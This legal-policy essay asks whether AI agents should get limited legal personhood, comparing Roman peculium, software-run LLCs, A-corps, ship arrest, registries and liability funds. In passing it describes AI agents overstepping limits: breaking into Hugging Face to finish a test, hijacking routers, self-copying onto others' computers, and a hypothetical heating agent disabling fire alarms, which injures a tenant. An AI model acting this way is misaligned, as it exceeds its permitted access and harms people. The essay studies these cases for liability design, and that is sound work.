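A bundle could also leave out the right to own property. Pagallo distinguishes between having rights of one's own and creating them for somebody else. On that distinction, an AI agent could make binding contracts for its deployer without owning anything itself. Such an agent might be useful in business, but nobody would gain by suing it because it would have nothing to pay damages with.

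### Legal personhood without moral status

An entity has moral status if its interests matter for their own sake. It can have moral status or legal personhood without the other. A company can own land, though nobody supposes it has feelings. Roman law treated enslaved people as things, although their suffering mattered as much as anyone's. *Beyond Personhood* (Baeyaert, 2025) traces the idea of a fictional person back to Roman law, where it let towns and religious bodies act as single units.

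Some arguments for AI personhood are moral, however. According to *Tool or Colleague?*, which argues against personhood for AI, Solum felt that denying it resembled the reasoning of American slave owners, though he ultimately rejected the comparison. Samir Chopra and Laurence White went further, suggesting that the denial might be chauvinistic. These arguments concern what an AI might deserve for its own sake. They would matter a great deal if some AI systems turned out to be conscious, but the case for a fund that pays for damage such as burst pipes doesn't depend on them.

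Scholars disagree about whether a legislature can make anything a legal person. New Zealand gave that status to the Whanganui River in 2017. Kurki denies that a body of water can be a legal person, even if a legislature declares it one, because he reserves the protective side of personhood for things that are valuable in themselves. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, think there is no underlying fact about personhood that a legislature could get wrong. They regard personhood as a bundle of obligations that a community assigns to solve a problem, and they would let courts sanction an AI without giving it a vote. The dispute makes little difference to compensation, because a victim can collect from a fund set aside for claims whether the AI agent owns it or a human holds it in the agent's name.

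A legislature can give an AI agent a small bundle of rights by statute, but it is harder to be sure the bundle will stay small, because the legislature cannot control what judges later read into a constitution. In *Citizens United* (2010), for example, the US Supreme Court held that the constitutional right to free speech protects companies' independent spending on elections.

### The slave's fund

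The oldest model for an AI agent's fund is the Roman *peculium*. An enslaved person could own nothing, and a creditor could not enforce a debt against them. But a master could let a slave manage and trade with a fund, such as some cash and a shop, which the master still owned. If the slave ran up a debt, the creditor sued the master, who generally had to pay no more than the fund was worth.

Suppose a slave trades in pottery with a fund of 1,000 sesterces, and owes 300 to the master and 1,500 to a clay merchant. The master could deduct his 300 first, leaving 700 for the merchant. But if the master had known about the trading, the merchant could insist that they share the fund in proportion to their claims, and would get about 833.

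The cap had other exceptions. A master who had authorised the particular deal owed the full sum, as did one who had appointed the slave to manage a business, if the deal was part of that business. If a master emptied the fund to cheat the creditors, they could claim as if the money were still in it.

Pagallo has proposed a digital *peculium* for machines that trade. The landlord might put €5,000 into a fund for his heating agent, and a shop that sold it valves could collect up to that amount. This would not require a new legal person, because the landlord would still own the fund and a creditor would still sue him.

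The *peculium* capped liability for deals, so the neighbour with the ruined piano would need a different rule. When a slave injured somebody or damaged their property, the master had to pay the damages or hand the slave over to the victim. Handing over the heating agent would do little to compensate the neighbour, because she could probably subscribe to the same software for a few euros a month.

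### A company with nobody in it

American law may already let software run a legal person. Bayern (2014) suggested using a limited liability company (LLC), a type of company whose owners can write almost any rules into its operating agreement. A founder sets up an LLC, writes into the agreement that a program will determine the company's actions, and then leaves the company. The LLC can own property, make contracts, sue and be sued, all under the control of a program that is not itself a legal person.

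The dispute is mainly about the founder's departure. Under a uniform act that many states have adopted, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members. Matthew Scherer, whose reply to Bayern is Scherer (2018), in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues*, thinks that an LLC with no members is not viable. But he agrees that there is a loophole, which works as follows:

1. The founder sets up two LLCs, A and B, with identical agreements that put the program in control.
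2. The founder makes A a member of B, and B a member of A.
3. The founder leaves both.

Each company now has a member, so neither dissolves for lack of one, and there is no human in either.

A court might refuse to accept this, since it defeats the purpose of requiring members. In *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, Bayern (2019) replies that the law already tolerates arrangements in which membership is just as nominal. For example, an LLC could have thousands of members who can act only unanimously, so in practice they would never act. He also points out that states generally recognise companies formed in other states, so it would be enough for one state to allow such companies. He rejects the idea that judges would block them out of fear that robots will take over.

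LoPucki, in *Algorithmic Entities*, accepts that anyone can give an algorithm legal personhood in this way, and this alarms him. The loop of two companies seems likely to work in at least one state, because it follows the wording of the statutes and a founder can choose the state. Even without the loop, a human member who never intervenes gives the program much the same control.

The LLC gives a victim a defendant, but nothing in the design requires the founder to leave any money in it.

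### The Algorithmic Corporation

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, in *How to Count AIs*, propose a company designed for AI agents, the Algorithmic Corporation or "A-corp". They begin with a story set in 2030, in which a man lets an AI agent speed up his home internet. The agent makes 17 copies of itself, consults another company's models and sends cheaper agents to examine nearby routers. Three months later the FBI tells the man that his network has been using a defence contractor's connection. The cheaper agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to owning the one that approved the connection.

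Assigning responsibility for an AI agent's acts raises two problems of identity. "Thin" identity means tying an act to a human who might be responsible. "Thick" identity means telling AI agents apart as lasting units with coherent goals, so that a penalty reaches the agent that did the harm. Arbel and colleagues want both because a careful deployer often cannot predict or prevent what an agent does. They compare the agent to a shop employee who attacks somebody. Suing the shop may be useful, but the law also needs to deter the employee.

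To create an A-corp, a human would have to register it and disclose that they own it. A sale of the A-corp would take effect only once the sale was on the public record. By contrast, Delaware and Wyoming let people form LLCs without naming the owners.

The A-corp then receives a secure digital key, which its owner gives to an AI manager. The manager can issue limited permissions to other AI agents, such as letting one copy look at network settings and another spend up to $100. Whatever an AI agent does with the A-corp's key or a permission counts as the A-corp's own act. This rule is stricter than the doctrine of apparent authority, because the A-corp cannot argue that a junior agent exceeded its authority.

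Owners would normally risk only what they had put in. Courts could still hold them liable for more under existing exceptions, such as piercing the corporate veil. Arbel and colleagues would accept unlimited liability if experience showed that victims needed it.

Their argument about thick identity is more ambitious. Almost any goal requires money and computing power, so an AI manager pursuing a goal will guard the key, check the agents it hires and avoid acts that could lead to damages. A-corps whose managers do this badly will run out of resources and "die". Over time, the survivors should behave like single agents that respond to the law, whether or not the AI is conscious.

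This partly answers Kolt's point that penalties work poorly on software, because an agent can respond to a loss of resources without fearing it. The reasoning suits an AI agent that runs a business for years. It suits the heating agent less well, since the landlord pays the bills and the agent has no plans for next year's money. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were trying to finish a test, and a fine months later would not have affected that goal. Competition also eliminates companies for losing money rather than for doing harm, so an A-corp that profits from fraud and never gets caught will survive.

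Thin identity also fails to cover AI agents that have no reason to identify themselves. An agent has to show its key when it wants a bank or a shop to recognise what it is doing, but an agent that breaks into a neighbour's router can simply not show one, and the victim still can't tell who is responsible. The key would help only if networks refused to deal with agents that lacked one. Arbel and colleagues do not expect voluntary adoption to be enough, and they call for compulsory registration in fields such as finance and healthcare in their summary of the proposal, *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026).

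LoPucki wanted to ban businesses run by algorithms because he expected them to be useful mostly for crime. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib reply that A-corps would help prevent crime by attaching names and assets to agents that will be operating anyway. That reply is convincing for a company with a disclosed owner, but not for the two LLCs that own each other.

### Argentina's automated companies

Argentina has come close to trying the idea. On 29 May 2026 its government sent Congress a bill on companies that operate through AI agents without needing employees, according to Marval's *Draft Bill to Structurally Reform the General Companies Law*. Such a company would have to put "Automated" in its name. On CLS Blue Sky Blog, the inventors of the A-corp write that the company would answer with its own assets for harm its AI agents caused, but they criticise the bill for not requiring keys, a special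 registry or disclosure of owners. Without these, a victim might know that an automated company had caused the harm but be unable to find out which one.

The government then retreated. iProfesional's *El Gobierno dio marcha atrás con las sociedades automatizadas sin participación humana* (2026) reported that on 19 August Patricia Bullrich, who leads the government's senators, said a human being or a legal person would have to answer for each automated company. She wanted the management to include at least one legal person competent to control automated systems. Abel's *Milei y el proyecto para crear empresas dirigidas por IA* (2026) reported that the bill was still in committee on 2 October.

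If the final wording lets any legal person fill the role, two automated companies might be accountable for each other, much as Bayern's two LLCs own each other. To prevent that, the law would have to require that a human be ultimately accountable.

### Ships and wolves

An A-corp has an owner from the start. Other designs try to deal with AI agents that have none.

Leibo and colleagues imagine an AI agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers, keeps running for years after its owner dies, and then harms somebody. Their model is the maritime claim *in rem* (against a thing), which lets a court arrest a ship that has damaged a harbour and sell it to pay the harbour, even if the ship's owner is hiding behind companies abroad. They suggest that a court could likewise seize an AI agent's money or "arrest" its software.

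The comparison with a ship fits an agent's money better than its software. A ship is valuable and can be in only one port at a time, whereas a copy of a freely available model is worth almost nothing and other copies can keep running without it. Arresting a ship also puts pressure on its owner, who often offers security to get it released, but nobody will do that for an ownerless agent.

A court can seize a ship without treating it as a legal person. In 1998 the House of Lords, then the highest court in the United Kingdom, held that a claim against a ship is really against its owners, although American lawyers often speak as if the ship were the wrongdoer. A legislature could similarly let courts seize the contents of an AI agent's digital wallet without making the agent a legal person.

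A proposal from December 2026 treats AI agents more like dogs. Seán Boddy of Harvard Law School and several co-authors sort agents by how dangerous they are and how closely they are tied to an owner, with the Pomeranian at one extreme and the wolf at the other (Legal Theory Blog, *Boddy et al. on a Charter of the AI Forest*, 2026). They base this on the law of England's medieval royal forests, which had different remedies for different kinds of dog. For example, people who kept large dogs near the king's deer had to have claws cut from the dogs' front feet.

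AI agents with owners would not become legal persons, but would have a "digital collar", an identification system showing what the agent can do and who is responsible for it. Agents without an identifiable owner could be incorporated, which would give them a legal identity, but they would need assets or insurance before they could use the open network. According to Legal Theory Blog, Boddy and co-authors expect some of these ownerless agents to choose to incorporate to get access.

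Reserving personhood for agents without an owner is better than giving it to all agents, because a deployer could not use it to limit their own liability. But the order of events is awkward, because an AI agent cannot buy insurance until it is a legal person and can make contracts in its own name. The state would have to incorporate the agent first and keep it off the network until an insurer accepted it.

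The table sets out how each design would work. In the last row, only the ownerless agents become legal persons.

| Design | Who creates it | Where the money comes from | Whom a victim sues | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Peculium* | The master | The master and trading profits | The master | The master withdraws the fund, or the slave dies or goes free |
| LLC run by software | A human founder | The founder, then its own earnings | The LLC | Dissolution under state law |
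| A-corp | A disclosed human owner | The owner, then its own earnings | The A-corp, and in some cases its owner | It runs out of money and computing power |
| AI agent treated like a ship | A legislature or court | The agent's earnings | The agent | A court seizes its money or software |
| Charter of the AI Forest | The state, perhaps at the agent's request | The agent's assets or an insurer | The incorporated agent | Probably loss of network access, once it has no assets or insurance |

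### When there is nobody to sue

The best argument for personhood is that someone harmed by an AI agent may have no person to sue. The agent's owner may have died or be hiding, or the agent may never have had an owner. Holding deployers strictly liable doesn't help victims in these cases.

An owner's death causes less difficulty than it seems to. Suppose the landlord dies in November and his heating agent, still running on a subscription he had paid for, lets the pipes freeze in January. His property passes to his heirs or, if there are none, usually to the state, and the neighbour can generally claim against his estate. An AI agent that pays for its own servers is a harder case because the heirs may not know it exists, but the money in its wallet still legally belongs to somebody.

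Hidden owners are probably much more common, and legal personhood helps least when owners are hiding on purpose. Hugging Face learned whose agents had broken in because OpenAI came forward. A criminal would not have come forward, registered the agents as a company, or left money in it for the victims.

Some software has no owner. Tornado Cash is a service that mixes cryptocurrency to conceal where it came from, and its creators gave up the power to change or stop parts of it. In 2024 a US appeals court held that the Treasury could not impose sanctions on those parts as somebody's property, because nobody could own them. Tornado Cash is not AI, though, and the users of a large network keep it running. An AI agent needs a lot of computing power, which it normally has to rent.

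An AI agent might also steal the computing power it needs. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites research published by Anthropic in October 2026 indicating that AI models may be able to copy themselves without access to a data centre. A copy that escaped onto other people's computers would have a last owner but no willing current one. Under England's Animals Act 1971, the keeper of an escaped tiger remains its keeper until somebody else becomes one. A similar rule for AI agents would make whoever let the copy escape liable for what it did next, provided a victim could identify them.

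AI agents with truly nobody behind them seem rare at present. The scholars who worry about them rely largely on imagined cases. The router story takes place in 2030, the AI agent that outlives its owner is a thought experiment, and Boddy and co-authors partly classify agents "as they will exist in the impending future". In Philadelphia and at Hugging Face, a large company was responsible and said so. This evidence is biased because incidents are much easier to document when a company admits to them. If an ownerless agent emptied someone's bank account, the bank would probably record it as ordinary fraud.

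### Refusing unregistered agents

A legislature could instead try to stop ownerless agents from operating. An AI agent depends on companies that rent it computing power, carry its traffic and move its money. The law could forbid these companies to serve any agent not registered to a human being or an existing company. Blycha and colleagues propose a system for this, in which AI agents would be registered as legal objects, each tied to at least one identified legal person, and software would check what an agent was allowed to do at the moment it acted. If the responsible person withdrew their authority, the agent would lose its permission to act.

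This register would resemble the one the European Parliament suggested in 2017, except that unregistered agents could not do business. Its main advantage over personhood is that it can prevent harm, whereas a compensation fund pays only after harm occurs. Parts of it are already in place, since JPMorgan Chase requires AI agents to identify themselves when they use its systems.

It would work best at banks and large cloud companies, which know their customers, and worst on websites open to everyone, such as the Philadelphia tip form. The police could have made everyone prove who they were, but that would have put off witnesses who wanted to stay anonymous. An agent running on stolen home computers, or on servers in a country without such a law, would also be hard to shut out.

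Personhood shares most of these weaknesses. The A-corp's key is useful only where somebody asks to see it, and Boddy and co-authors rely on network restrictions to persuade wild agents to incorporate. An agent that can run on stolen computing power has little reason to do so. And if network restrictions can force an agent to register, they can also force it to find a human or a company willing to answer for it. An insurer prepared to cover the agent could take on that role. If nobody will, even for a fee, the agent is probably too risky to allow onto the networks.

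The agents most likely to incorporate are harmless ones that have lost their owner. Suppose a programmer builds an AI agent that maintains a free map of mountain paths and pays for its computing from donations. She dies, and thousands of walkers keep using the map. One of them breaks his leg at a bridge that the agent still shows as open, though it collapsed years ago. If the agent had been incorporated, it could have carried insurance to compensate him. A charity running the map could also have carried insurance under existing law, as long as someone was willing to be its trustee.

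## Would limited personhood leave victims better off?

Limited personhood would usually leave victims worse off if it made an AI agent liable for harm instead of its deployer. The deployer would have less reason to prevent accidents, and the agent would often be unable to pay compensation. Victims could gain if the agent were liable as well as the deployer, or if there were no deployer to sue.

### The judgment-proof problem

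A person or company is judgment-proof if it has too few assets to pay the damages it owes. Steven Shavell showed in 1986 that this affects safety as well as compensation, because people have no reason to fear losing money they don't have. Cowen and Pearson point out in *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents* that telling a ten-year-old a mistake would cost $10 million might have no more effect than saying it would cost $10,000.

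Suppose a company uses AI agents to run the boilers in its ten laundries. Each year there is a 5% chance that an agent will overheat a boiler and burn down the building next door, which would cost the neighbour €1 million. Safety valves for all ten boilers would cost €20,000 a year and cut the chance to 1%. They would reduce the expected annual harm from €50,000 to €10,000, so they are worth buying.

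If the company is strictly liable and can afford to pay €1 million, it will buy the valves, because they cost €20,000 and save it €40,000 in expected damages. If a legislature instead turns the agents into a single legal person with €100,000 of its own, and makes only this entity liable, the entity can never lose more than €100,000. Its expected damages are then €5,000 without the valves and €1,000 with them, so the valves would save it only €4,000. They would pay for themselves only if the entity had at least €500,000.

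The company can weaken the incentive further by creating ten entities, one for each laundry, with €10,000 each. The total is still €100,000, but the neighbour can claim only against the entity whose boiler caused the fire, and so collects only €10,000. The valves therefore save just €400 in expected damages across all ten entities.

The table compares these arrangements with ordinary fault liability. It assumes that the company itself has plenty of money and that courts would recognise a failure to buy the valves as careless.

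| Who is liable | Does anyone buy the valves? | Yearly chance of a fire | What the neighbour gets after a fire | Average unpaid loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company, if careless | Yes | 1% | Nothing | €10,000 |
| The company, strictly | Yes | 1% | €1 million | €0 |
| One entity with €100,000 | No | 5% | €100,000 | €45,000 |
| Ten entities with €10,000 each | No | 5% | €10,000 | €49,500 |
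| One entity with €100,000, and the company for the rest | Yes | 1% | €1 million | €0 |

Neighbours as a group lose more when only the entity is liable, because there are five times as many fires, even though a neighbour whose building burns down would rather have €100,000 from the entity than nothing from a careful company. If courts cannot detect carelessness, however, the company would skip the valves under fault liability too. The average unpaid loss would then be €50,000, and the entity would be slightly better for victims.

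Owners can already split up a business this way using ordinary companies. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton*, a New York case from 1966, a man was injured by a taxi whose owner had ten companies, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance of $10,000. The state's highest court held that splitting up the business was not enough to make the owner personally liable.

### One defect, a thousand entities

A taxi owner needs paperwork and fees to set up ten companies, but AI entities could cost almost nothing to create. Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank models the economic consequences, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026). In the model, personhood separates an entity's assets from its owner's and limits liability to the entity's assets. Zucca examines when this still gives people enough reason to take care.

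Zucca's first finding is that cheap entities undermine capital requirements that apply to each entity. If the law required capital in proportion to the size of an entity's business, for example, the laundry company could comply by putting €10,000 in each of its ten entities. Putting a few agents in each entity helps little, because with two laundries per entity the neighbour could still reach only €20,000 of the €100,000.

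The second problem is that many entities run on the same AI model, so one defect can cause harm through all of them at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 laundries, each with a 1% chance per year of causing a €1 million fire. If the fires are independent, the insurer can expect about ten a year and will usually see between 4 and 16, so it can charge each laundry a little over €10,000 and pay every claim. If the fires would instead all come from one faulty update, with a 1% chance per year of overheating every laundry's boiler on the same night, the average yearly cost is still €10 million, but the insurer would owe nothing in most years and €1 billion in one year out of 100 on average.

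The developer's incentives therefore matter more than anyone else's, since only the developer can fix the model. Yet Zucca argues that under current rules the developer bears only a small fraction of the harm the model's defects cause. Zucca compares this to securitisation, in which a bank bundles loans and sells the right to the repayments. The developer resembles the bank, and the victims resemble investors who never chose to invest and cannot judge the risk. Financial regulators require the seller in a securitisation to keep at least 5% of the risk.

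In the laundry example, 5% would be far too little. If each of the 1,000 entities has €100,000, together they can pay €100 million of the €1 billion, leaving €900 million unpaid. Suppose the developer could spend €2 million on tests that halve the chance of the faulty update from 1% to 0.5%, preventing €5 million of expected harm. Testing would save the developer only €225,000 if it bears 5% of the unpaid loss, but €4.5 million if it bears all of it.

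Zucca concludes that the developer should bear nearly all of the loss that deployers cannot pay, and the full harm if nobody can observe its safety work. Deployers who can see that a model is well tested will pay more for it, because the testing reduces their own expected damages, by €500,000 in total in this example. If they can't tell, the developer has no financial incentive to reduce those damages unless it is liable for them too.

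The third problem concerns capital rules that aim only to keep a company solvent. European insurers, for example, must hold enough capital to survive 99.5% of possible years. If the chance of the faulty update is 0.4%, an insurer could meet this standard without holding any capital for it. Reducing the chance to 0.1% would prevent €3 million of expected harm a year but would not reduce the capital the insurer needs. The insurer would therefore have little reason to reward a developer for making the update safer.

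To make limited liability compatible with proper care, Zucca recommends three changes:

- Courts should combine the liability of entities under common control.
- Developers should be liable for harm from defects in their models and hold capital to pay for it.
- Regulators should judge capital rules by the incentives they create as well as by whether they keep companies solvent.

The first change would undo the laundry company's split, but the neighbour would still get only €100,000 and the valves would still not be worth buying. Developer liability would do more, though it covers defects in the model, not a deployer's decision to save money on valves.

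Developers can be judgment-proof too. As Lawfare explains, a firm's liability is effectively capped at what it can pay, and the race to release powerful models gives firms further reason to underinvest in safety. A post on the Oxford law faculty's blog proposes "shared residual liability" for the leading AI companies, modelled on the associations through which American insurers cover a failed insurer's claims. The other companies would help pay what one could not. This would give them a reason to watch each other's safety work, but a careful company might resent paying for a reckless competitor.

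### Insurance, capital and owners

Compulsory insurance would restore much of the incentive to take precautions if the insurer could check for them. It might charge the laundry company €50,000 a year without the valves and €10,000 with them, plus its own costs. The company would then buy the valves. Insurers have inspected steam boilers since the nineteenth century, so checking for valves is realistic. But the policy must cover the whole loss. If cover stops at €100,000, fitting the valves cuts the premium by only about €4,000, and the company again has too little reason to buy them.

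An AI agent's behaviour is harder to price. Insurers rely heavily on a customer's past claims, and Cowen and Pearson warn that an agent could abandon its legal identity after a claim and start again with a clean record. *Agents, Inc* (Werbach, 2026) proposes a register that would give insurers better information. Basic registration would give an agent a unique identifier, and full registration would require a surety bond, in which a third party promises to pay up to a set amount if the agent does not. Insurers would still need a way to recognise an old agent under a new name.

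A minimum capital of €500,000 per entity would give the laundry company just enough reason to buy the valves. It would also discourage splitting, because ten entities would need €5 million. But a neighbour who lost €1 million in a fire would still recover only half, and the same minimum would be far too high for an agent that books restaurant tables. A legislature would have to set different amounts for different risks, which brings back the problem of measuring those risks.

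High capital requirements can also push activity elsewhere. Cowen and Pearson expect that if American banks had to hold 80% capital, much lending would move to less regulated companies. Similarly, an agent could pay a person to open an account and act as its legal front. Broughel replies in *Operation Chokepoint for AI Agents* that some offenders evade any regulation, and that such rules are worth having if they improve behaviour at the margin. This is a fair defence of capital rules, but it does little for a person harmed by an agent without capital.

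Claims against owners would fix the problem most directly, as the last row of the table shows. The Expert Group expected victims to try to pierce the "electronic veil", but courts set aside a company's separate personality only in exceptional cases. In 1985 the American scholars Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel compared such rulings to lightning, because they are "rare, severe, and unprincipled". A company deciding whether to buy valves is therefore unlikely to worry much about being held liable as their owner.

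A statute could make owners' liability more predictable. In *Against Limited Liability*, LoPucki proposes a federal law that would make the beneficial owners who control a business liable for harm its entities do to others. The laundry company would again have to pay for its fires. But LoPucki would base liability on actual control rather than the capacity to control, which may not suit AI entities because an owner who lets software run the business could claim to control nothing. For AI entities, liability should probably depend on the power to intervene, whether or not the owner uses it.

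Delaware may move in the other direction. A draft law there would create an "Artificial Intelligence Company", run by AI agents and intended to help shield its owners from liability for what the agents do. Jenkins (2026) reports that legislators will probably receive the bill in 2027, and that the law professor Ann Lipton doubts it would protect owners as intended. Limited liability does not normally excuse people from paying for their own carelessness, so an owner who deploys a dangerous agent might still be liable.

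The draft could also weaken the position of the company's trading partners. According to *Delaware's Artificial Intelligence Company*, by The Innovation Attorney, a contract would bind the company only if the agent's compliance system could prove the agent had acted within its authority. A wholesaler could deliver an ordinary order of coffee to a café and then discover that the café's system had no such proof. By contrast, the doctrine of apparent authority would require the café to pay.

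### A person with nobody to question

Like the EESC, *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) warns that people could use artificial persons to escape responsibility and "hide behind synthetic fronts".

The International Tin Council shows how a new kind of legal person can surprise its creditors. Governments set it up to stabilise the price of tin, and in 1985 it ran out of money while owing banks and metal traders hundreds of millions of pounds. The creditors sued the governments, but in 1989 the House of Lords held that only the council owed the debts, because it was a separate legal person and no rule made its members pay. The governments later paid part of the debt in a settlement.

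A legislature could avoid that result for AI agents by stating who pays when the money runs out. Money alone does not answer an objection from Shruti Rajagopalan of George Mason University's Mercatus Center. According to Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI*, she argues that for two thousand years every non-human legal person has worked through human officeholders whom the law can find, question, prosecute and replace. Her examples include Roman corporate bodies, modern companies, Hindu idols, rivers and the waqf, an Islamic charitable endowment.

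In India, a temple's deity can own land, which a human manager looks after. If the manager sells the land and keeps the money, a court can question and remove him. If an AI agent manages its own property and nobody holds the manager's post, the court can seize what is left of the money but has nobody to summon. Blycha and colleagues likewise describe companies as legal persons whose responsibilities ultimately lead back to identifiable humans.

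Every earlier legal person needed human officeholders to act, so history cannot prove that a legal person must have them. It does show that officeholders provide answerability. Rajagopalan also thinks they matter for deterrence because "only humans respond to the incentives the law creates".

That last claim is too strong if Arbel and colleagues are right that software can respond to a loss of resources. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) makes a similar argument, but concedes that companies respond to fines through the people inside them, and that it is still unclear how personhood would affect AI behaviour.

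Cowen and Pearson identify a gap in the argument for deterrence that they call the incidence problem. A temporary combination of a model, some code and some context makes the decision, but a registered legal entity pays the fine. An agent that can work through several entities, or without any, may lose little when a court punishes one of them. A fine may also function as the price of breaking a rule. If blocking a rival's deliveries earns €50,000 and the fine is €20,000, an agent that maximizes only profit will block them.

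Rajagopalan tests agency law, product liability, enterprise liability, negligence and strict liability on three types of case: one company builds and runs the agent, one known company builds it and another runs it, or nobody can identify the builder or the operator. She finds that all five fail at some point in the third case because there is nobody to hold responsible. Personhood would not fix this, since the victim could name the agent as defendant but would still have no representative to deal with, no assets to claim and no way to stop the agent.

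Her alternative borrows from the rules for aircraft, ships, drones, driverless cars and haulage companies. It has six layers: registration, identification, verification, financial responsibility, lifetime traceability, and suspension. Financial responsibility would deal with the judgment-proof problem if the required amount were large enough. The scheme resembles a good version of limited personhood with a human ultimately responsible, which suggests that legal status adds very little to the protection these safeguards give victims.

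### The case for adding a debtor

Supporters of limited status often accept much of this. Baeyaert favours recognition that depends on the context and leaves ultimate liability with humans. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) think governments should grant limited status selectively. They think businesses may be reluctant to deal with an AI agent they cannot sue for breach of contract, but they also warn that people could use the status to offload liability.

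Mocanu (2022), in *Gradient Legal Personhood for AI Systems*, objects that critics are too confident about existing law. The Expert Group assumed that the risks of AI could generally be attributed to existing persons. Mocanu calls this wishful thinking when those persons cannot be identified, such as when too many companies contributed to the system. Brensing (2026), in *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI*, also presents personhood as a practical response to responsibility gaps.

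If the people behind the agent remain liable for whatever it cannot pay, making the agent liable too cannot easily leave victims worse off, and it may spare them a long search for a defendant. But Parliament's 2020 proposal would have done much the same without personhood, so personhood helps victims most when there is no operator to sue.

Members of the public seem torn about punishing the software itself. In two survey studies with 3,559 participants, published in 2021, Gabriel Lima and three co-authors compared people's views of electronic personhood and of existing ways to assign liability. Participants wanted to punish AI systems and robots for wrongdoing, even though they did not think these systems had mental states. Yet they did not believe the punishment would deter anyone or achieve retribution, and they were unwilling to give the systems the assets and physical independence that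 punishment would require.

These answers show what people find satisfying, but not which rule would make them safer. They also suggest a political risk, because a legislature could satisfy the wish to see a machine punished by passing a rule that takes nothing from anyone, and voters might then care less whether the company behind the machine pays.

### Laws against AI personhood

Several American states have barred AI from legal personhood. Idaho was the first, with a 2022 law that also denies personhood to animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements" but preserves the status of existing kinds of company (*Idaho Legislation*). North Dakota's ban became law in April 2023 (Bloomberg Law, *US States Target AI With a Medley of Regulatory Measures*, 2023), and Utah followed in 2024. In April 2026 Tennessee amended its definition of "person" to exclude AI, algorithms, software, hardware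 and any type of machine, with votes of 93 to 2 and 26 to 6 (FastDemocracy).

Legislators in eight other states have introduced similar bills. Oklahoma's House passed one by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, but LegiList's *HB 3546* shows no progress after 21 April. An Ohio bill would also declare that AI systems are not conscious. Trau (2026) reported in November, in *Ohio likely won’t pass AI regulations before year ends*, that the state was unlikely to pass any AI regulation before its December deadline. James (2026) reports in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* that Kentucky Representative Adrielle Camuel is proposing a law to prevent AI from being considered a person or used as a shield from criminal liability.

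Legislators have had different reasons for these bills. The early ones were largely a reaction to campaigns for the rights of rivers and animals. Ohio's sponsor has cited the belief that only humans bear God's image. Oklahoma's sponsor wanted to stop companies from shifting "accidents onto the AI", as The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) reports.

A ban on personhood only partly achieves that last aim. It prevents a court from holding the software liable, but it does not make the deployer or developer liable. If a careful landlord owed nothing for a flood before the ban, he still owes nothing after it. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* therefore argues that bans do not sharpen corporate accountability. California's AB 316 more directly addresses companies that blame their software.

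The bans may also leave open the most practical route to an AI-run legal person. AI Frontiers notes that they do not settle whether software can run a company. A founder in Tennessee might therefore still put a program in charge of an LLC, which would raise the same judgment-proof problem as an electronic person.

The clearest effect of the Idaho and Utah statutes is on judges. Liebman (2026), in *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, writes that they stop courts, agencies and lawmakers from recognising AI as a legal person. The Nonhuman Rights Project, an animal rights group, has challenged Utah's law for violating the separation of powers, and the case was pending in June 2026. A state legislature can repeal its own statute, so The Regulatory Review goes too far when it says that the laws close the question permanently. It suggests that bans expire after ten years unless legislators renew them. AI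 Frontiers prefers narrower bans, for example on AI voting, along with small trials of limited legal status.

The Law Commission of England and Wales, which advises on law reform, raised legal personality for AI systems in its July 2025 discussion paper, *AI and the Law*. It described this as a possible, if radical, response to cases in which nobody is liable for harm caused by an autonomous AI system. It made no recommendation, and suggested that current systems might not be advanced enough to justify the change.

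## Who pays for the same accident under each category?

In a hypothetical accident that causes €550,000 of losses, between €0 and €430,000 goes unpaid, depending on the AI agent's legal category and what the victims can prove. How much money the defendants have matters at least as much as the category.

### The accident

A property management company ("the manager") runs a block of flats for its owner and tells its AI agent to cut heating costs. Whenever the fire alarms go off, they shut down the boilers, and every restart wastes gas, so the agent switches the alarms off. It also orders new boilers that do not fit the building. One night in January 2028, an old boiler starts a fire.

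- A tenant sleeps through the start of the fire and suffers injuries worth €300,000 in damages.
- The fire destroys €50,000 of tenants' private belongings.
- The boiler supplier claims its price of €120,000 and cannot resell the boilers.
- The shop next door is undamaged but loses €80,000 in profits while the street is closed.

The manager has €200,000, including any insurance. The developer, which built both the model and the agent, can pay any amount. The results below also depend on these assumptions:

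- The accident happens in an EU country that applies the new Product Liability Directive, and the agent came on the market in 2027.
- Working alarms would have prevented every loss except the supplier's.
- The supplier had no reason to doubt the order, so it binds the manager, or the agent itself if the agent is a legal person.
- Nobody else pays anything, including the building's owner, the maker of the alarms and the victims' own insurers.
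- Vicarious liability, where it applies, covers the shop's lost profits.
- If the agent is a legal person, it has €300,000 in capital and insurance, it is liable without fault, and its insurance covers every kind of claim.
- Tenants who can claim from the developer do so first, and the developer seeks no contribution from the manager or the agent until the other victims have their money.

"Unpaid" covers both losses that nobody owes and debts that nobody can pay.

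### If the agent is property

If the tenants prove that the agent was defective, the developer owes them €350,000, because the directive covers injuries and private belongings. The manager owes the supplier €120,000, and the supplier needs to prove little more than the order and the delivery.

The shop recovers only if somebody was careless and national law compensates pure economic loss. If the manager was careless and the law covers the loss, the manager has exactly €80,000 left after paying the supplier, so everyone gets paid in full. Otherwise the shop bears its €80,000 loss.

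The tenants must prove the damage, the defect and the causal link. In the Council of the EU's text of the directive, a court presumes the causal link if the damage is typical of the defect, and injuries to sleeping people are typical of silent alarms. The court also presumes a defect if the agent lacked logging that the law required. An agent that silences fire alarms to save gas should fail the safety test fairly easily. The alarms might fail it too, because courts must consider how connected products can foreseeably affect each other. If any heating software could switch the alarms off, the alarm maker might also be a defendant.

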